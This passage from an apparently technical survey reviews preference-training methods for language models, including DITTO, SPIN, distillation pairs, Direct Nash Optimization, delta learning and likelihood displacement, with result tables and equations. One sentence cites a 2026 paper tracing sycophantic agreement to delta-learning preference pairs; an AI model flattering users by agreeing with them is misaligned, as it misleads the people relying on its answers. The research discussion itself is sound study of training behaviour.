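|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 68.8% |
| SFT | Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| Participant's own prompt | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Prompting without examples | GPT-4 | 27.3% |

This is stronger evidence than the author test, because the participants chose the email they preferred rather than the one that most resembled a sample. They also got slightly better results by supplying examples than by describing what they wanted. Compared with DITTO, few-shot GPT-4 overused words such as "greatly" and "appreciate", which come from stock phrases that the participants found hard to remove by prompting.

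The sample is small, though. Each method contributed only 32 emails, and each email appeared in four comparisons, so the 128 judgments are not independent.

### Which parts of DITTO matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and tested the results on the CMCC authors.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| Without comparisons between rounds | 68.1% |
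| Without replay of older samples | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Updating the reference model, as SPIN does, had by far the largest effect. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which the DPO loss could explain. The loss gives little weight to pairs in which the demonstration's log ratio is already well ahead of the sample's. A fixed reference model preserves that lead from one round to the next. A new reference model resets every log ratio to zero, so all the pairs return to full weight, however well the model has already learned the same seven texts. SPIN also updates the reference model, but it uses 50,000 demonstrations, so the model is much less likely to memorise any one of them.

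Drawing all the samples at the start, rather than drawing fresh ones during training, also lowered the win rate by almost 13 points. Using ten samples per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by 21% in relative terms and reduced the variation between authors, but using more than ten helped little further. The win rate was 31.5% higher in relative terms after four rounds than after one. It began to fall after about six rounds, probably because the model had started to overfit.

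Adding demonstrations helped less than one might expect. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. Consistency between the demonstrations may matter too. When a language model scored how well each author's texts fitted together, authors with higher scores tended to show larger gains over few-shot prompting (a correlation of 0.42), though with no more than 20 authors this could be due to chance.

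DITTO also needs a starting model that already follows instructions. In a test with the base version of Mistral, which was not trained to do so, SFT won 10.4% of comparisons against DITTO and few-shot prompting won 9.4%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that a handful of texts is too few to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like one person.

### Four demonstrations against 500 labels

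A user could also teach a model by choosing between pairs of its responses. To compare the two kinds of feedback, one of DITTO's developers wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of responses from Mistral 7B. The researchers then trained one model with DITTO on the demonstrations and others with DPO on up to 500 of the labels.

When the pairs came from the original Mistral model, even 500 labels brought no improvement relative to DITTO. Labels did help with pairs from Mistral after SFT on the four demonstrations, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500. One of the demonstrations shows why the original model's pairs were of so little use. In it, the developer invites lab mates for "EYE SCREAM" because it's "getting really friggin hot". If Mistral never writes anything like that, both emails in every pair are conventional, and choosing either one doesn't convey the developer's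 style.

A label takes less time to give than a demonstration, but labeling probably takes longer overall because it requires so many more examples. If a label takes 20 seconds and an email takes five minutes to write, 500 labels take almost three hours, while four emails take 20 minutes.

The result comes from one person with an unusually distinctive style, and the researchers measured it with only 20 pairs of outputs. The DPO models also trained on fixed pairs, while DITTO drew new samples every round. Labels on fresh samples might have worked better, because the samples would have moved closer to the developer's style during training.

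A few labels can be enough to align a model to one user if the model has already learned how to interpret them. *POPI* (2025) describes a method that uses four to eight labelled pairs per user, but only after training on 20,000 samples per dataset. DITTO, by contrast, needs no data from other users.

### Time and lost abilities

With seven demonstrations, DITTO took 15 minutes on one GPU, compared with two minutes for SFT. Most of the extra time goes to sampling. The training time is short for one person but adds up for a service with many users, since each needs a separate training run.

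A more serious problem is that the model loses other abilities. Some DITTO models refused to write programs and answered, "I have no idea how to write code." On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a model trained on one CMCC author solved 13%, down from 31% before training.

Shaikh and colleagues recovered the lost score by turning off the personal training. They had trained with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and stores the changes from training in a small add-on called an adapter. Before each task, they gave the original model the user's demonstrations and had it choose whether to use the adapter. It left the adapter off for the programming problems, and the score returned to 31%.

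This only works around the damage. The decision was easy because a programming problem looks nothing like a personal email. But a request to explain a piece of code to a colleague in the user's own style would need both the adapter and the ability it impairs.

### Choosing a better rejected response

Later research casts doubt on simply preferring the user's text to any response from the model. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with LLaMA2-7B and 50 users per dataset, each with a long writing history. After SFT on that writing, they ran DPO with the user's text as the chosen response and a random sample from the base model as the rejected one. They also tried pairs in which both responses came from the SFT model.

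To form these pairs, they sampled ten responses to each prompt and scored them with ROUGE, which measures how many words a response shares with the user's demonstration. They then looked for two responses with a large difference in score that the model didn't yet rank correctly. The demonstration is used only for scoring and is never one of the two responses compared. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on new prompts.

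| Task | SFT | DPO, user's text preferred to a base-model sample | DPO, pairs of the SFT model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.367 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.327 | 0.499 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.164 | 0.264 |
| Amazon books | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.386 |

Preferring the user's text made the SFT model worse on three of the four tasks. DITTO draws samples from the current model and uses a learning rate 50 times lower, so this isn't a direct test of it, but the result suggests that the recipe is fragile without those precautions. Comparing two of the model's own samples has the advantage that the model can't learn to separate them by author. But ROUGE, which counts shared words, was used both to select the training pairs and to measure the outcome, so the gains may not reflect a closer match in style.

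Jin and colleagues also found no clear benefit from drawing new samples every epoch, whereas DITTO depended on fresh samples. The difference may arise because DITTO's chosen responses never change, which makes an old set of rejected samples steadily easier to distinguish from them.

Other researchers keep the user's text as the chosen response but select the rejected one more carefully. They disagree about what to look for:

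- *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) draws several samples from the generic model and rejects the one that a model trained on the user finds least typical of that user. This gives a strong contrast, but the model may already find such pairs easy to separate.
- *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) looks for a rejected response that is close to the chosen one. It removes a character's typical vocabulary from the prompt, so the model writes a bland line with the same content. It also discards pairs in which one response is much longer than the other, because the model could otherwise learn to prefer a certain length.

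When a user edits a model's draft, the draft is a natural rejected response. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the edited version both as a demonstration for SFT and as the response preferred over the draft in DPO. The pair reflects the user's actual judgment, and because the two texts share most of their content, there are fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn.

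### DITTO against prompting

DITTO's advantage over prompting has not held up against stronger models. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the author test with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Cho had also worked on DITTO. The new test used the same two datasets and seven training texts per author, and kept the ten authors from each dataset whom the judge identified most reliably. The judge, GPT-4o, was given five texts by the author and explained its reasoning before choosing.

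TICL applies DITTO's idea through the prompt. The model tries to write one of the author's texts, with other texts by the author as examples. It then compares its attempt with the original and explains what is wrong with the attempt's style. The failed attempt and the explanation both go into the prompt, and the process repeats.

| Method | Win rate against DITTO, emails and essays | Win rate against DITTO, news | Win rate against the author, emails and essays | Win rate against the author, news |
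|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Few-shot, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| TICL, GPT-4o | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Few-shot, Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL, Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

With ordinary few-shot prompting, Claude 3 Sonnet clearly beat DITTO on both datasets, while GPT-4o lost to DITTO on emails and essays but beat it on news. GPT-4o was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing, but that can't explain why Claude did better still. The news results are less reliable. Claude beat DITTO on 54% of news prompts without seeing any examples, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the articles were in Claude's training data.

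The failed attempts helped mainly because of the explanations. On emails and essays, removing the explanations lowered GPT-4o's win rate against the author from 31.0% to 23.5%, and removing the attempts as well lowered it to 21.0%. TICL needs a capable model. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini did poorly with it because they imitated the failed attempts in the prompt.

Gârbacea and Tan (2025) report in *HyPerAlign* that prompting can beat DITTO even when both use Mistral 7B. Their method infers a list of the author's traits from a few texts and puts the list in the prompt. It won about 67% of comparisons with DITTO on both datasets. However, a 70-billion-parameter model inferred the traits, and the judge used the same list to decide which text was better, which favours a method that follows the list.

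In one of their examples, an email about a lab social ends with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!", and the list of inferred traits includes that line as evidence of the writer's humour. The prompted model then copied it word for word into an invitation to Thanksgiving dinner. A judge with the trait list would count the copied line in the model's favour, but the writer probably wouldn't send it. DITTO's invitation was blander but made sense for the occasion.

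Even where prompting beats DITTO, it may not capture a person's style well. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five texts by each of 400 everyday authors. They checked the results with classifiers trained to recognise authors rather than a language model judge. The models had some success with news and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts, and more examples helped little. A commercial detector still readily identified their output as machine-written.

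When the same model is used for both, training on an author's texts still seems to work better than prompting with them. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen wrote titles for research papers, it scored 0.461 on ROUGE-1 after SFT on an author's earlier work, and 0.372 when prompted with five examples. Their method changes the model's next-token scores directly to approximate the effect of SFT. It had the highest average score across three tasks and came close to SFT with less than 7% of the computation, so the benefits of training may not require a separate set of weights for every user.

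Training looks most promising when there is much more text to learn from than one person's seven emails. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares prompted models with versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the books of 30 living authors, and credits the fine-tuning with expert-level writing.

DITTO therefore remains a reasonable choice for someone who has to use a small model, for instance to keep private emails on their own computer. With a leading commercial model, putting the same texts in a prompt is simpler and probably works better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet both date from 2024, and newer models are likely to widen the gap. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the method, because both comparisons used DITTO only with Mistral 7B.

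## Using a stronger model's outputs as the preferred responses

A stronger model, the teacher, can answer prompts much faster and more cheaply than a person. To build comparisons, a developer has the teacher and the model being trained, the student, answer the same prompt, then labels the teacher's answer as preferred without having a judge compare the two. The original SPIN experiments in effect did this, because ChatGPT had written their demonstrations.

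Preferring a teacher's answer over the student's own trains the student to imitate the teacher and also penalises what the student currently writes. SFT on the same teacher answers would only do the imitation. Another option is to have a judge rank several of the student's own samples, but the student then learns only from the best of what it already produces, and a teacher's answer may contain knowledge that none of those samples do. But the preference label in a teacher-student pair is correct only when the teacher's answer is better.

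### Distillation with teacher-student pairs

Distillation trains a small student to reproduce the abilities of a large teacher. *PLaD* (2024) uses preference pairs for this because a small model lacks the capacity to match everything its teacher might write. The teacher and student first go through SFT on half of a task's data, then both respond to the prompts in the other half. With $y_T$ for the teacher's response, $y_S$ for the student's and $m$ for a chosen margin, PLaD's basic loss is

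$$\max\big(0,\; m - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_S \mid x)\big)$$

Unlike the logistic loss in SPIN, this loss reaches zero once the teacher's response leads by $m$ in log-probability, so training stops widening the gap. On Anthropic's helpful dialogues, a reward model scored the trained student's answers above the reference answers 27.74% of the time, compared with 26.96% for the teacher's. This difference is too small to show that the student had become better than the teacher.

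A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can use them as well as its text. DPKD, for example, runs DPO with the teacher as the reference model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DistiLLM-2* that this earlier method often produces degenerate sentences. With Mistral-7B as the teacher and a 1.8-billion-parameter student, the negative log-probability of student responses rose to about 91, compared with about 20 for teacher responses. They attribute the problem to the very low probability that the teacher assigns to the student's responses.

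The exact solution shows the same problem. If the rejected responses come from the initial student $\pi_0$, the derivation used for SPIN gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_T(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This overshoots the teacher for any finite $\lambda$. In the three-response example used for SPIN, with the teacher as the demonstrator and $\lambda = 1$, the trained student's probabilities would be 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, compared with the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

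DistiLLM-2 drops the logistic loss and applies a different KL divergence to each source of responses. On the teacher's responses, it minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \alpha\pi_T + (1-\alpha)\pi_\theta)$, which makes the student more likely to produce them. On the student's responses, it minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, (1-\alpha)\pi_T + \alpha\pi_\theta)$, which makes the student less likely to produce what the teacher would not. Mixing the two distributions also limits the log ratio inside each divergence to at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 2.3 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

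Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher. A good phrase in the student's answer therefore doesn't have to lose probability just because the student wrote it. But the method needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which the developers of closed models rarely provide.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, bring a judge back in. The method, DNO, aims for a policy that no other policy beats under the judge's preferences, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The practical version is DPO in rounds. They trained Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds on about 20,000 new prompts each:

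1. The student writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo writes one.
2. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, scores all six on a six-point scale.
3. An answer can be chosen only if it scores 5 or 6, and the rejected answer must score at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough if the chosen answer is the student's.

GPT-4-Turbo's answer is therefore one of six candidates, and a pair can consist of two student answers. Rosset and colleagues compared this method with versions that always prefer the teacher's answer. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with its own.

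| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 10.8% | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4-Turbo's answers | 8.0% | 11.6% | 1,420 |
| SPIN, with GPT-4-Turbo's answers always chosen | 16.1% | 16.2% | 1,922 |
| DNO, using only pairs that the teacher wins | 19.2% | 21.6% | 1,795 |
| Full DNO | 25.0% | 22.6% | 2,228 |

SPIN clearly beat plain imitation (SFT) here, although the SFT run used a learning rate about ten times lower than most of the contrastive runs. Adding pairs in which the student beat the teacher, along with pairs of two student answers, raised the length-adjusted win rate by only one point, though Rosset and colleagues conclude that a student must also learn from pairs in which it beats the teacher. Keeping only the pairs that the teacher clearly won gained more than five points over SPIN.

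Other tests are less favourable. On MT-Bench, SPIN scored 7.55 and full DNO 7.48. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 44.8% under SPIN and to 54.2% under DNO. GPT-4-Turbo was the teacher, the judge during training and the judge on AlpacaEval, so the win rates partly measure how well the student learned to produce responses that GPT-4-Turbo rates highly.

The judge's scores show what happens when the student catches up.

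| Round | Student's average score | Teacher's average score | Pairs won by the teacher | Pairs won by the student against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 4.99 | 30,700 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 20,300 | 19,400 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.59 | 7,100 | 32,400 |

By the third round, labelling every teacher answer as chosen would have produced about 100,000 pairs, many of them wrong. The number of pairs somewhat exaggerates the student's lead, because a student answer needed only a one-point margin to beat the teacher's. On average, 1.9 of the student's five answers to a prompt did so. The student's average score was still higher than the teacher's, so always preferring the teacher no longer made sense.

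### Revising the student's answer

A teacher can also edit the student's answer, which, like user edits, leaves fewer irrelevant differences between the two responses in a pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLAIR, which prompts GPT-4-turbo to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement with minimal changes, then labels the revision as chosen and the original as rejected.

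In one example, a table lists five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, counts two in one sentence and three in the next. The revision corrects the first count and keeps most of the outline. It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a careful revision includes some changes that don't matter.

They trained the student on 32,000 prompts with several kinds of preference pair. The table gives the largest gain among 18 saved checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is the paper's own loss.

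| Chosen response | Rejected response | SFT on the chosen response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Student's answer | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | Student's answer | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Student's better answer, according to GPT-4-turbo | Student's other answer | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |

DPO made the student worse when the chosen responses were GPT-4-turbo's unrelated answers, while SFT on the same answers helped. The preference loss rewards any difference between teacher and student, so it can amplify irrelevant ones. The answers' low probability under the student does not explain the failure, because revisions also start out improbable, and the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses change in much the same way whether the chosen responses are revisions or unrelated answers.

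The revisions' advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Averaged over all checkpoints, revisions with APO-zero gained 2.93 points. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, the best checkpoint gained 5.95 points with revisions and 5.35 with judged pairs of the student's own answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, revisions with APO-zero gained less (+5.08) than SFT on GPT-4-turbo's answers (+6.99), and judged pairs gained the most (+7.63).

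Better pairs also need a suitable loss. Suppose the chosen responses deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the student already writes at the level of 9. Raising the probability of the chosen responses would then make the student worse. Anchored preference optimization (APO) has two versions for these different situations. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, they are

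$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one by more. APO-zero suits a teacher that writes better than the student, and APO-down suits one that writes worse. APO-down did best on a fourth dataset, in which a model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen responses. On the pairs with GPT-4-turbo's unrelated answers, SFT beat every preference loss, including both versions of APO.

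### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea behind the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 preference pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a student model can improve by training on pairs whose chosen response is no better than what the student writes itself, as long as the rejected response is even worse. They call the gap in quality between the two responses the delta.

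An artificial experiment isolates the effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs trained the model to write more headings, but none included a response rejected for having too many. When the researchers reversed the labels, the average fell to 1.1.

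The main experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which the Tülu 3 developers had used as the starting point for DPO. One small model wrote the chosen responses, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected ones. No judge checked the pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own score | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
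| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's comparisons | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched Tülu 3's own data, which relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the best pairs, and training on its labels instead didn't help much, giving a score of 62.9.

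An important exception to these averages is the MATH benchmark, where the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 against the student's 31.2, so its mathematical answers were often better than the student's. GSM8K is a stricter test of the hypothesis because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.2 there, well below the student's 76.0. Preferring its answers to the 0.5-billion-parameter model's still raised the student to 79.8.

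The Llama model that supplied the preferred responses scored 75.7 on GSM8K, and training on its preference pairs raised the student to 81.5. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report a score of 46.4 for what appears to be SFT on the weak responses. That is far below the score of the model that wrote those responses, so weak answers alone cannot explain the drop. The format of the answers or the SFT settings may have contributed.

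### Two sources for the rejected response

In delta learning, the rejected response usually comes from a third model, while SPIN and PLaD take it from the student. The exact DPO solution shows why this matters. If the chosen responses follow the distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones $\pi_r$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

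When the student supplies the rejected responses, $\pi_r$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta = 1$ the two cancel and the student copies the chosen model, as in SPIN. If a third model supplies the rejected responses, the two don't cancel, and the student adjusts its own distribution by the difference between the chosen and rejected models.

If the student answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the chosen model 70% and the third model 60%, preferring the chosen model's answers to the student's own would lower the student's accuracy to 70%, but preferring them to the third model's would raise it to 86%. In the second case, the student's odds of being right rise by a factor of 1.56, the ratio of the chosen model's odds to the third model's. Any habit, good or bad, that is more common in the chosen model than in the third grows in the same way.

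An experiment by Geng and colleagues also supports this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, training it to prefer a weaker model's answers to its own, the average fell to 63.2.

Taking rejected responses from a third model also has a drawback. Training may suppress mistakes that the student never makes, and it corrects mistakes unique to the student only by accident, because they don't appear in the rejected responses.

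### The guarantee in logistic regression

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner. Each model is a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions and classifies a point by which side it falls on. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, $\theta^*$. The student learns to prefer labels from the classifier $\theta_c$ to labels from the less accurate $\theta_r$. On average, each step moves it along

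$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student and the two classifiers make with $\theta^*$. The step points partly towards $\theta^*$ whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, however poor both classifiers are. It also contains their errors, which may reinforce the student's. With $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the part of each normalised direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, training helps at first if

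$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Errors common to both classifiers cancel, but errors that the student shares with only the better classifier can harm it. Random errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and classifiers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such pairs help the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. However, language models train on overlapping text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

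The theorem guarantees an improvement, but the improvement can be tiny. In the same example, with exactly perpendicular errors, moving along $v$ raises the student's accuracy to 80.2% at best. Moving about twice as far brings it back to 80%, and moving indefinitely far lowers it to 57%, below the accuracy of both classifiers. The result supports the idea that weak pairs can move a student in the right direction, but it does not explain a six-point gain in a language model.

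### Use in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

*Olmo 3* (2025) confirms that its developers used delta-learning pairs. They first tried to update the preference data from its predecessor, OLMo 2, by using better models to write the responses, but this brought no improvement. Results improved once they widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses. They combined delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT because each kind improved different benchmarks. The best amount of preference data varied by task.

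BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook* summarizes a guide by Hugging Face, which developed the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. The summary gives the pairing that Lambert reports, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, as an example, and adds that SmolLM3 used APO. That choice fits D'Oosterlinck's advice, since APO-zero is meant for chosen responses that are much better than the student's.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which traces a safety problem to such pairs, lists the same two Qwen models as the original sources for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A 32-billion-parameter teacher is much stronger than either student. Both projects therefore show that pairs with a large gap can work without a judge for each pair, but they don't test the bolder claim that the chosen response can be as weak as the student's own.

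### When a gap in quality doesn't help

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models' responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the student's own.

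Two pairings made the student worse. Both took the chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Training lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. The researchers suspect that the student learned to avoid good behaviour because both kinds of response were much better than its own. A larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses, or a rejected response closer to the student's level, should reduce that risk.

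Results also depend on which models write the preferred and rejected responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2's mixture of preference data | +3.18 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | +1.32 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | +0.17 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | +0.15 |

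The two Qwen3 pairs gave almost the same result, although one teacher is eight times the size of the other, so a teacher being too much stronger than the student can't fully explain the poor results. A poor match between the prompts and the student can't fully explain them either, because the pairs also did badly with OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the mixture was designed for. A single pair of models may differ in the same narrow ways on every prompt, which a mixture of sources would avoid.

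Results on reasoning tasks are mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compared two preference datasets. One preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a 3-billion-parameter model's, and the other paired correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. DPO improved the student by a similar amount with either dataset. But in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model's outputs to those of its 3-billion-parameter version lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several steps.

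The same paper also examined pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The larger model gave the correct answer in 84.5% to 89.1% of these pairs for search, but only about 66% for reasoning. In the remaining third of these reasoning pairs, the student was trained to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Pairs with exactly one correct answer make up less than a quarter of the data, and in most pairs both answers were wrong.

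## Adding a supervised loss to the preference loss

Two pairings in the delta-learning experiments made the student worse, and both lowered the probability of the chosen responses along with that of the rejected ones. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the margin between the two. A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

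The added supervised term, which many papers call the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss, has weight $\alpha$. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes it as a common regulariser for DPO and similar losses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the TRL training library includes it as a built-in option.

### Summed or averaged over tokens

The effect of a given weight depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities of the chosen response's tokens. Suppose DPO trains with $\beta = 0.1$ on two 100-token responses that each start with a log-probability of −100.

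| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response's log-probability | −100 | −110 |
| Rejected response's log-probability | −100 | −150 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| Supervised term with weight 0.2, averaged per token | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Supervised term with weight 0.2, summed | 20 | 22 |

The DPO loss is now almost zero, although the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable. The averaged term rises by only 0.02, so the total loss still falls. The summed term rises by 2.0, which is more than the DPO loss fell, so training would not settle at these values.

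A published weight therefore means little unless we know how the loss was normalised, and papers aren't always clear about this. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the supervised term as a sum, but reports that at a weight of 0.5 the weighted term roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.693. The unweighted term must then have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but not as a sum over a whole response, so the code probably averages. The paper tested five weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0.

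### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They showed that it can happen with a single comparison between two one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate with one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one random prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

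| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and "Yes" after a space |
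| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The probability mostly moved to other spellings of the chosen answer when the two answers had opposite meanings, but it often moved to an answer with the opposite meaning when the two were similar in meaning.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Its last layer stores a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the rest of the network turns the text so far into another vector, the hidden embedding. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

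In a simplified example, each token's vector has a single coordinate that measures agreement, with values of −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +3 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1, towards agreement. A push of one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and "No" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 3. This reduces the preference loss by widening the margin between "No" and "Never", but "Yes" gains the most.

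Training also changes the token vectors, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, a single comparison between two tokens can never lower the chosen token's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the squeezing effect as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland had analysed this effect with a fixed hidden embedding, where the upward push on the chosen token offsets it. The proof therefore counts against the squeezing effect as a full explanation of why chosen responses become less likely.

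The 2026 work also mentions an argument that DPO must lower the chosen response's probability, because the average log ratio equals a negative KL divergence. That holds if the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model. For demonstrations, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

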